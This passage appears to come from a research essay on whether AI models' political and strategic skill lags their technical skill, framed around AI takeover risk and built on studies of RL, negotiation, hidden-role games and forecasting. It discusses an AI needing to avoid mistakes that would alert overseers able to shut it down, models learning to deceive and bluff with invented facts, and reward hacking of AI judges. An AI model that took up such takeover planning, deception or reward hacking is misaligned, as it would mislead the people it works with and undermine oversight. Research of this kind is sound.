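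Political advisers have some ways to check their work as they go. In the earlier example of the bill that needs 51 votes, the AI adviser could ask each wavering member how they intend to vote. But a member may lie, and asking may alert the bill's opponents, whereas testing a program doesn't change it. This suggests that a model would gain less from self-correction in politics than in software, and that the gap in level could be wider than the one METR measured.

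Software and research also differ from politics in other ways that make the comparison weaker evidence for or against a lag. Many of the faults that METR's reviewers found concerned documentation, formatting and a project's own conventions, which have little to do with understanding rivals or allies. And if Greenblatt is right that taste does not carry over well between fields, a model with poor taste in research could still have good political judgment, perhaps from the many accounts of politics in its pretraining text. The results from software and research make a level lag in politics plausible, but they can't show how large it is or whether it is growing.

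## Why strategic judgment is hard to train from outcomes

A developer could try to train a better political strategist directly, by letting a model run campaigns and reinforcing whatever it did in the ones it won. RLVR produces good programmers this way, and an election result is as easy to check as the result of a unit test. But political results make a poor training signal. A long campaign produces only a single win or loss, and that result arrives late. It also depends on luck and on other people's choices as well as the strategist's. And the political world changes in response to each campaign, so a plan that won the last one may lose the next.

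### How much a result can teach

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a model can learn from a win or a loss. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model wins with probability p, one result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A win-or-loss result gives an average of 1 bit of information, the maximum, when the player has a 50% chance of winning. When the chance is 1%, the average is only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is a loss that everyone expected. A beginner who wins one campaign in a hundred would therefore need about 12 campaigns to get as much information as an evenly matched player gets from one.

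*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns from every token (a word or part of a word). Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a score, so it gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens. An AI political adviser that wrote a million tokens a day would produce 365 million in a year-long campaign, and the result would still provide at most one bit.

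These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Despite this inefficiency, reinforcement learning has succeeded in mathematics and code, where attempts take few resources. Ord's best guess is that it makes a model much better at the tasks it trains on but does little for its broader abilities. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more computing power in reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more when the model answers. He also suggests that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation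 to the next would take roughly a millionfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are thin.

### Waiting for the score

Waiting for results would slow training even if every result were perfectly informative. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had to wait until 2022 to score forecasts that experts had made in 1997 about which countries would have nuclear weapons 25 years later. Some of the forecasts about nuclear war run until 2097.

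AI companies release new models every few months, so a model that planned a two-year campaign would be out of date before the result came in. Developers could use the result to train a later model, but that model might no longer make the same choices, so it might learn little from how they turned out.

### Telling skill from luck

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one strategy really wins more often than another. The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and demands an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the strategies win with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of campaigns needed with each is roughly

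n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The table gives results for several pairs of win rates. Its last two columns show the total for both strategies, first for a ten-minute puzzle on one machine and then for a year-long campaign.

| Win rates compared | Attempts with each strategy | Total time for ten-minute puzzles | Total for year-long campaigns |
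|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 6 hours | 34 campaign-years |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 30 hours | 180 campaign-years |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 5 days | 770 campaign-years |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 22 days | 3,120 campaign-years |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 | 1.5 years | 78,400 campaign-years |

A hundred machines working in parallel could compare a 55% success rate with a 50% one on the puzzles in a little over five hours. Year-long campaigns could also run in parallel, but the world has only about 200 national governments. Smaller contests are more numerous. For example, the United States elects 435 members of its House of Representatives every two years, but these races tend to swing together with the economy and the president's popularity, so they provide less evidence than 435 independent contests would.

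Reinforcement learning makes many small updates without testing each one for statistical significance. Many of these updates are wrong, and the method relies on the errors canceling out. This still means averaging the same noisy results, so it also requires a large number of them.

The top rows of the table are more encouraging for a developer, because it takes few campaigns to detect a big difference. A model could learn to avoid disastrous plans from the results of a few dozen campaigns, but it would need far more to learn to beat a competent rival by a few points. A model trained on outcomes might therefore become a mediocre strategist fairly soon and then improve very slowly.

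### Crediting the right decision

Even when a developer knows that a strategy works, the model has to learn which parts of it to repeat. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, every decision in a successful attempt gets the same credit. The adviser on the bill that needs 51 votes might offer a clever concession and later needlessly insult a committee chair. If the bill passes, training makes both the concession and the insult more likely. Correcting this would take many other campaigns, some with insults and some without.

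The learning signal for each decision gets noisier as the number of decisions in a campaign grows. Suppose a good strategy wins 70% of campaigns, an ordinary one wins 50%, and the difference comes equally from 100 separate decisions. Each decision then adds 0.2 percentage points to the win rate. By the standard used above, 90 campaigns with each strategy would show that the good one is better. To show that one particular decision helps, a developer would need about a million campaigns with it and a million without it. Each campaign can provide evidence on all 100 decisions at once, so the developer would not need another two million for every decision, but the number would still be impractically large.

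Game-playing programs reduce this problem by learning to estimate who is ahead at each point, which lets them credit a move as soon as it improves the position. They can learn these estimates because they play millions of games. A political adviser might use polls or promised votes in the same way, if those are reliable signs of progress. Developers have several methods for supplying such intermediate scores, but these methods have their own problems.

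### When more experience doesn't help

Enough data can overcome luck, but it may not help when a model is used in a world that differs from the one it trained in. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the target setting in which they use what they have learned. It calls a learning environment kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

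Their opening example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue, and his predictions were always right because his hands were spreading the disease. An AI adviser could make the same kind of error if it predicted that a senator was beyond persuasion. The campaign would not call, the senator would vote no, and the training data would record a correct prediction.

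Hogarth and colleagues list other distortions that would affect a model trained on politics. One is survivorship bias, in which failures are missing from the record, as when people judge new businesses by the ones that still exist. Political memoirs probably have the same bias, since publishers prefer winners. Another is the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never find out whether they were just unlucky. Reinforcement learning is also susceptible, because after a few early losses it makes a tactic rarer and then collects less evidence about it.

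Environments that change over time are usually wicked too, although Hogarth and colleagues except change that follows a learnable pattern, such as the seasons. Political opponents change their tactics less predictably. If an AI adviser wins three campaigns by courting rural mayors, its rivals will court those mayors first in the next campaign.

A wicked environment can sometimes be replaced with a kind one. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a sequence of outcomes from a simulated random process, then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people typically get wrong. This worked because the experimenters knew the true probabilities and could build them into the simulation, whereas nobody knows the equivalent facts about a parliament.

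### What political experts learn from experience

People face the same obstacles. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition was remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Some nurses, for example, meet both conditions and can detect infections in newborns before blood tests do. Long-term political forecasting fails on both counts. Kahneman and Klein call it a "zero-validity" environment, meaning that outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and describe the feedback from failures of long-term judgment as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

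Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to Big Think. As Collins summarises the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts outperformed undergraduates but did barely better than someone who assigned equal probability to three possible outcomes, and years of experience made no difference. Kahneman and Klein took a bleaker view of the same research, reporting that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers and that the task was "simply impossible".

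Tetlock and colleagues think reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The original study never showed that their forecasts were as bad as random guesses, and it had no data on forecasts beyond five years. When the 25-year forecasts could be scored, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. The questions also concerned things that change slowly, which are easier to predict than most of what a strategist needs to know.

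Practice with scored forecasts may produce better results than experience alone. In Wharton Magazine's *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, Tetlock describes tournaments between 2011 and 2015 in which tens of thousands of people answered about 500 forecasting questions from the US intelligence community. Some did quite a bit better than chance and beat more demanding baselines.

Forecasting is only one part of strategy, and perhaps not the most important part. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as a high-validity environment, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though the outcome is uncertain. A general may have no idea how a war will end and still know that cutting the enemy's supply line will help. If politics is like war in this way, a model could learn political skills, and the main obstacle is a shortage of practice.

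Human strategists face the same difficulty, so if nobody can learn much from political outcomes, an AI would not have to be very good to match them. Machines may even do better than people where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgment with mechanical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the rest. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the rules' advantage to consistency, since a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time. But such a formula needs many similar cases and stable conditions, which few political campaigns offer.

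### How people manage with few campaigns

Some people do seem to become excellent strategists after only a few campaigns. This is partly luck. If 1,000 people each fight five evenly matched contests, about 31 will win all five by chance, and historians will probably write about those 31. But luck probably doesn't explain every successful career, and the strategists who weren't just lucky must have learned their skill from something other than final results.

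People bargain, flatter and form alliances from early childhood, and a frown or a change of subject shows them within seconds that a remark has gone wrong. These small encounters are much easier to learn from than an election, and a politician has had many thousands of them before she first runs for office.

People also practise in their heads. The fire commanders Klein studied had more than a decade of firefighting experience, and had probably imagined and discussed many more fires than they fought. In an emergency they usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they found a fault. Reading history may give a strategist similar material, as Seth Herd argued against Lee. Lee's own explanation was that evolution had given people good judgment before they began.

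The calculations in this section therefore apply only to learning from final results. A learner that already understands people and can read their reactions along the way might need very few campaigns. This weakens the case that AI's strategic competence lags its technical skill, because pretraining may give a language model some of that understanding, and every conversation with a user gives it reactions to read. But the politician learned from people who responded to her, while a model in pretraining only reads about such exchanges.

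### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

The difference between reading about a task and doing it is central to Reed's case against a sudden leap to general superintelligence. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He imagines an AI company whose models take over its research and improve themselves inside a data centre, cut off from the rest of the economy. He predicts that their test scores would rise sharply but their ability to run a company or win an election would hardly change.

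Reed argues that AI models get good at what they practise and at little else. As a sign of this, he points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which says each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to correct a single observed failure. He reasons that if models had one general ability that improved across the board, developers would not have to teach them skills separately.

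Models can practise programming because programmers have put an enormous amount of code online. Reed argues that for most other tasks, the internet holds only descriptions, commentary and advice. Nobody has published a step-by-step archive of how people negotiate with the Houthis. He compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching a chess program from commentary without showing it any games. Claude, for example, writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

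Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation would solve this problem. First, researchers who don't already understand a task can't tell whether success in their simulator means success in reality. Second, and more seriously, many outcomes depend on what millions of other people want, and those preferences don't exist as data until people act on them. Reed spends weeks planning his games of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, but his plans are useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

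Reed understates how much material there is to learn from. Negotiation happens largely in words, and court transcripts, parliamentary debates and published letters record people doing it, though usually only the public part. He also concedes that AI companies can practise some marketing, communications and legal work on their own business. His argument is stronger for coalition-building and long campaigns, where the important conversations are private and no transcript shows which ones mattered.

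### Learning on the job

One objection to Reed is that AI systems will learn to do more with less data. People need far fewer examples than language models do, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Reed answers that past gains in efficiency seem to have come mostly from better data, and that even a thousandfold improvement doesn't help when there are no relevant data. But if court transcripts and letters contain even a little of what a model needs, a much more efficient learner would get much more out of them.

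A more serious objection is that an AI might not need the data in advance, because it could learn as it went in an unfamiliar situation, as capable people do when they change jobs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt described how developers might train this ability by building a huge variety of artificial environments in which the model has limited resources, must work out what is going on and ends up worse off if it blunders. He expects that a model that mastered enough of these would become good at learning quickly from feedback in general. It could then join a chip manufacturer with little specialist knowledge and learn the job there.

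Greenblatt sees the beginnings of this in software. By his rough estimate, current models can understand a large unfamiliar program in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

Patel was not convinced this would extend to politics. He said a very bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to train, practise and consult people would do a pretty good job, since most fields are "fundamentally pretty shallow". Patel also asked how anyone would check that the ability had carried over, since a year of running a business doesn't fit inside a test environment. Greenblatt suggested trying the model on unfamiliar real tasks for a few days. But a trial that short can't reveal much about plans that take years, because delay, luck and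 opponents' reactions matter more as a plan gets longer.

AI research has a similar difficulty, which Greenblatt considers the most likely bottleneck to automating it. A company can afford only a few of its largest training runs, so it gets little practice at deciding how to set them up. Companies therefore experiment on smaller models, which they can afford to train many more times. A political strategist could likewise start with town councils, but these have weaker players than a national parliament and may reward different behaviour.

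Reed anticipated the objection about learning on the job. He argues that researchers can't design or compare methods of learning without a varied set of real problems to test them on, and that human learning evolved in response to such a set. Greenblatt's artificial environments are meant to supply that variety. The two disagree mainly about whether these environments can do so, and neither has experimental evidence about politics. A commenter on Reed's essay offered a middle position, in which companies deploy AI in a few easy industries and the experience gained there is enough for others.

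If Reed is right, AI will gain strategic skill as businesses and governments use it, so the length of any gap depends partly on how fast they adopt it. If Greenblatt is right, a model could enter politics with little experience and improve from one conversation to the next, but it would still make its early mistakes in front of other people. An ordinary adviser can recover from such mistakes, but an AI system attempting a takeover might not, because its first serious mistake could alert the people able to shut it down.

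## Training social and strategic skill without a clean checker

An AI system that had practised in a safer setting first would make fewer mistakes in front of people. Developers can't have it practise on a thousand election campaigns, but they can give it smaller tasks that a program can score, such as playing a board game about alliances, haggling over a used bicycle or forecasting next month's news. Several research groups have now done this with language models. Their results are evidence against the second premise, that strategic and social skills are hard to check automatically, at least for skills that a model uses within one conversation. It is much less clear that the gains extend further.

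### Games with a winner

In Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and then all reveal their troop movements at once, so nobody knows whether an ally has kept a promise until it is too late to react. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that it combined a language model of 2.7 billion weights with planning algorithms and needed extensive training on human play. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, mainly by choosing better moves, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

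Strategic skill can develop before social skill, although the argument for a lag treats both as arriving late together. In Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy, strategy was well ahead of persuasion. A likely reason is that the game has fixed rules, so a program can calculate what follows from any set of moves, but no rule determines the effect of a broken promise. Some versions of Diplomacy can be played well without talking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the program Diplodocus, which played one such version, repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. It played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval one.

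Newer experiments train the language model itself on the result of the game. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used games such as Werewolves, in which most players try to identify someone who is hiding their role. They first trained a small model of 4 billion weights to imitate winning turns by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when its side won and penalize malformed moves. The main run took about 52,000 games, roughly as many contests as 240 years of elections to the US House of Representatives would supply.

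The table shows how often the model won. The familiar opponent is Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that the trained model faced throughout reinforcement learning. The new opponent did not appear in its training.

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained games, familiar opponent | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Three new games, familiar opponent | 39% | 40% | 54% |
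| Finding the hidden player, familiar opponent | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Finding the hidden player, new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Staying hidden, familiar opponent | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was better at exposing liars, both against Gemma, its training opponent, and against a new opponent. It was also much better at fooling Gemma, but no better at fooling the new opponent. It may have learned Gemma's weaknesses more than a general skill of deception, although one new opponent is too few to be sure.

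The model's success in new games was fragile too. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, the win rate in new games rose to 51% and then fell back to 38%, about the same as the untrained model's. Training for too long made the model's messages formulaic and its habits rigid. On a wider set of 17 games, the improvement came mostly from hidden-role games, and play in bluffing games did not change significantly.

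He and colleagues also tried self-play, in which the model plays both sides. This raised its win rate against Gemma from 57% to 69% in the games it trained on, even though it had never faced Gemma in training. So a developer doesn't need a strong opponent to start with. But self-play led to less stable progress and weaker results in new games than training the model as one player among others. Copies of a model share its assumptions, so a message that persuades them may not persuade anyone else.

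### Negotiation scored by the deal

Many negotiations end with a number, which makes them easier to score than a coalition. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SocialRL to train another model with 4 billion weights on six kinds of negotiation. The model haggled over second-hand goods, divided camping supplies, agreed job contracts and arranged meetings on behalf of a user. It received a score between 0 and 1 only at the end of each negotiation.

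For a buyer of second-hand goods, the score was

(listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − buyer's target price),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In one example, a seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. A price of $242 would score 0.5. The untrained model opened at $209, leaving itself no room to bargain, and eventually paid the full $275, which scored 0. The trained model opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250 and settled at $190, which scored 1.

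Hua and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each kind of negotiation. The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). So a few hundred rounds of training can make a small, weak negotiator as good as some much larger models, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.708 and beat the specialists in five of the six domains.

The untrained model's worst habits were giving in too soon and revealing private information. In one of the two haggling domains, 62% of its opening messages gave away its spending limit or budget, and training almost eliminated these leaks. Hua and colleagues blame the training that makes assistants helpful and agreeable, and found that frontier models also abandon contested positions after limited resistance. If a model negotiates badly because its developers trained it to be agreeable, part of the level lag comes from that training,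 and a developer who wanted a tougher negotiator could remove that part with little effort.

Training also taught the model to bluff. In the second-hand trades, references to market prices rose from under 4% of the buyer's messages to about 30% after the model learned to imitate skilled bargaining and before reinforcement learning began. The simulation contained no information about comparable prices, so the model had made some of these claims up. Hua and colleagues treat this as a limitation, but it also bears on takeover risk. It suggests how easily a model can learn deception along with bargaining skill, since a reward based only on the deal reinforces any lie the seller believes.

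Training in one domain affected the others unevenly. Training on second-hand goods raised the score in the other price-haggling domain from 0.174 to 0.491, but slightly lowered the average score in the remaining four. Training on meetings reduced the score for second-hand goods from 0.318 to 0.167. Training on job contracts, which cover five issues at once, slightly raised scores in four of the five other domains. Hua and colleagues reached an average of 0.627 by training one model on all six domains in a carefully chosen order. A random order gave 0.578, so combining more kinds of practice doesn't automatically produce a good all-round negotiator.

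These scores also depend on information that real negotiators lack. For job contracts and shared supplies, the program compared each deal with a fair and efficient one, which it could calculate because it had access to both sides' private preferences. A real negotiator knows what a deal is worth to its own side, but can't easily tell whether a poor deal was a mistake or the best the other side would have accepted.

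In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues tested whether explicit training in theory of mind helps. They asked the model to write down what the other side wanted, choose its action and then predict the response. Asking for these steps without training the model on them lowered its average score across four domains from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of GPT-5.2 following the steps raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 after training on examples of the actions alone. Models that were better at predicting the other side's next action negotiated better, while skill at inferring preferences made little difference.

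### Questions about what people believe

Theory of mind is easier to test than negotiation because a researcher can write a story and a question with one right answer. In a typical story, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model must say where the absent character thinks it is. Harder questions add layers of belief, such as where one character thinks another thinks the object is.

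Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded a model with 7 billion weights for correct answers to theory-of-mind questions. It improved on the kinds of question it practised, from 27% to over 90% on one dataset. On an unfamiliar dataset called OpenToM, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model. The gain also disappeared when the form of the question changed. A model that had mastered yes-or-no questions about a set of conversations did no better than before training when it had to list which characters knew something.

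One dataset contained questions with up to four layers of belief. After training on one to three layers, the model answered 73% of the one-layer questions correctly but 94% of the four-layer questions, which it had never seen. Genuine reasoning should get harder with each layer, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had found a pattern in how the stories were written.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified such a pattern in that dataset. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule alone gives 99% accuracy on the questions with three or four layers. Zhong and colleagues checked eight datasets and found similar shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on. The earlier failure therefore shows what happens when a model practises on flawed questions,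 and is weaker evidence about whether it could learn from good ones.

Zhong and colleagues then used the four datasets that passed their check. A model trained only on OpenToM's one-layer questions answered 74% of the dataset's two-layer questions correctly, up from 46%. They also made small changes to the stories that reversed the answers, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The fully trained model's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while the accuracy of a model trained to imitate correct answers fell from 83% to 66%. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning taught some real reasoning about the characters.

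The evidence that this reasoning carries over to other datasets is weaker. After training on OpenToM, the model improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on one unfamiliar dataset and from 62% to 71% on another. Zhong and colleagues had themselves found that the second dataset contains shortcuts, so only the smaller gain, about three percentage points, is clean evidence.

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses how models predict what people will do from what they believe. In one of its stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking. Before predicting what she would do, the model had to write a short if-then rule, for instance that she will make the drink if she thinks the pitcher still holds oat milk. This raised average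 accuracy to 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning.

The test questions came from the same four datasets as the training questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about generalization. The gains averaged about 11 points on each of the two datasets in which Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts, but only about 4 and 2 points on the others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the shortcuts faster. Even at its best, this kind of training teaches a model to understand characters in a short story, who never react to what it says.

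### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting practice uses real events instead of invented characters. To avoid a long wait for results, developers ask the model about events that have already happened and hide everything published after the forecast date. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this kind of learning as an extension of RLVR to questions that later events settle.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model was released before any of these events took place, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. It searched old news, read articles and gave a probability for each possible outcome. For most events it did this as of several different dates, which made 3,965 exercises in total.

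The reward was based on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives three candidates chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the favourite wins, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the least likely candidate wins, it is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34. A model gets the best score on average by reporting the chances honestly. Ye and colleagues had to leave out a common step in reinforcement learning that rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, because it can push a model towards the wrong probabilities.

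On later events, the model's average score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, so before training the model was only slightly better than a blind guess. After training, it was better both at finding evidence and at turning evidence into probabilities. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on a fairly small model and reported a score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference means little with only 265 questions, but matching a much more expensive model is still impressive.

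It's not yet clear how well these skills transfer. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that nobody has tested whether the skill of one forecaster trained on news questions carries over to expert tournaments or real-money trading.

Forecasting comes closest of the methods here to strategic judgment about the real world, because a good strategist must predict how voters, rivals and markets will behave. But developers can use past events to train forecasting only because a forecast doesn't change the outcome. An AI adviser could practise predicting how a senator voted in 2025 and then look up the answer. It couldn't practise changing her vote this way, because the record shows only how she responded to the offers she actually received, not how she would have responded to others.

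Ye and colleagues' model could also keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but training did not reward it for writing notes that proved useful later. Preparing for benefits that are months away is a large part of strategy, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

### Judges that a model can learn to please

When a task has no winner, price or recorded outcome, developers can use another AI model as a judge. The judge scores each attempt against written criteria, called a rubric, and the score becomes the reward. If the task is to advise someone on finding 51 votes for a bill, the rubric might cover whether the plan names each wavering member's main concern, offers something that meets it and avoids promising the same post to two people. The judge can score a plan in seconds, before anyone knows whether it would work.

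This method can in principle be applied to any social or strategic task. He and colleagues report that most existing methods for training social skills rely on AI judges, which often rate how well each character achieved its goal in a role-play. They avoided AI judges because they consider such judges expensive, unreliable and vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

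Reward hacking happens because training favours whatever raises the score most easily. Suppose a better coalition plan and a more confident opening paragraph each earn one extra point, but the model needs 1,000 attempts to find the plan and only five to find the opening. It will learn the confident opening first. If the judge also rewards warmth, length and references to historical statesmen, the model can keep raising its score for a long time without finding a better plan. Developers can rewrite the rubric to close each loophole, but they have to notice it first, which is hard when nobody knows what the best plan looks like.

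A judge also can't reliably reward judgment that it lacks. Most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested did no better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals experts would prefer, so their verdicts on research taste would have been mostly noise. Rubrics should work better where faults are easy to recognise, such as insulting an ally or forgetting an earlier promise, so training with them may produce a competent diplomat more easily than an exceptional one.

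Games and negotiations only partly avoid the problem. Their rules decide who wins, but the result depends on how the other players react to what the model says, so an AI opponent is in effect a judge of the model's persuasiveness. That would explain why He and colleagues' model learned to fool Gemma but not the new opponent.

### Records of real use

AI systems that already work with the public produce a different kind of practice material. A company whose AI agent sells to real customers, perhaps millions of them, has a record of every conversation and knows who bought something. Reed expects most data on work outside coding to come from this kind of use.

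Such records are hard to turn into training tasks. A developer can show a model the first half of a conversation and ask it to write the next message, but the customer's recorded reply was to the old system's message, not the model's. The developer could instead reinforce whatever the old system said in successful conversations, but this repeats the credit assignment problem and favours messages that the old system happened to send to people who were going to buy anyway. A company can remove that bias by choosing at random which customers receive which message. If sales close the same day, it could compare two messages on 100,000 people within a week, but nobody can run such an experiment with coalition governments.

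The records are better suited to training prediction. The developer hides the customer's reply, asks the model to predict it, and compares the prediction with what the customer wrote. This gives the model millions of questions about how people respond, with known answers and none of the artificial patterns that spoiled the theory-of-mind datasets. It would also train the ability that Hua and colleagues found most closely related to successful negotiation. The records would still lack private political bargaining unless politicians began to conduct it through AI systems.

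### From short episodes to long campaigns

A strategist in a takeover would have to plan over months against people who respond. The table compares the methods on those two requirements.

| Method | Who responds to the model | How long an attempt covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | Other AI models | One game |
| Negotiation for a score | A counterpart with preferences set by the developers | About three to five turns |
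| Theory-of-mind questions | Nobody | One short story |
| Forecasting past events | Nobody | Up to several months |
| Rubrics and judges | A role-play partner, or nobody | Whatever the judge can read |
| Records of real use | Real people, but only to what the old system said | Usually one conversation or sale |

Forecasting can cover months, but nobody reacts to the forecaster. The other side does react in the games and negotiations, but each attempt ends within a single sitting. A judge could grade a plan for a two-year campaign, but the grade would measure how convincing the plan looked. None of these methods gives a model practice at holding an alliance together for a year while rivals try to break it up.

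The second premise is therefore too broad. Programs can check haggling, short games of deception and predictions about the news well enough to produce large improvements, even in small models. Companies with larger models and more computing power could probably go further. The premise is much stronger for coalition-building and long campaigns, the skills that matter most if a takeover has to be political.

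Developers might close part of this gap by combining the methods. They could train one model on forecasts and records of real use to predict how people respond, then let a second model practise long campaigns against those predictions. A simulated year of politics might take an hour. But small errors in the simulated people could add up over a long campaign, and the second model could learn to exploit them, as He and colleagues' model may have done with Gemma. A strategy that relied on those errors could fail with real people even if it always worked in simulation.

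## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over

Developers may not need to train social and strategic skill directly if a model picks it up while training on mathematics and code. The fourth premise is that this mostly doesn't happen. Researchers have found that skill transfers between technical subjects, but unevenly. There is much less evidence on negotiation, deception and understanding people, and most of it can't separate the effect of training from other causes.

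### How to measure transfer

The best test is to measure how well a model negotiates, train it only on mathematics, then measure again. Since nothing else has changed, any improvement beyond chance must come from the mathematics training.

Comparing models that are already released is easier, but it provides little evidence about the effects of mathematics training. If a reasoning model beats an ordinary chat model at the same game, the cause could be that the reasoning model is newer, as it usually is, or that it is larger, was trained on different text or practised negotiation directly.

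Many recent models let users turn thinking on or off. Comparing the two settings in the same model rules out differences in size and data, because the weights are fixed. But the training is also the same, so the comparison measures the effect of extra thinking on an answer, not the effect of training on mathematics and code.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

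| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
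| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model's score on every test, though only barely on following instructions. Imitation training helped almost as much with competition mathematics but made the model worse at five of the other seven tests. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference among more than 20 released models, and Zhong and colleagues saw one in their theory-of-mind training.

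Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average percentage gain in other subjects by that in mathematics. This gave about 80% for other reasoning tests and 29% for tests that need little reasoning. These figures make transfer look broader than it was, because a model that starts near zero on a test can show a very large percentage gain. Leaving out the planning test lowers the first figure to about 15%, and leaving out the conversation test lowers the second to about 5%. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the expected format, so some of the largest gains may come from learning that format.

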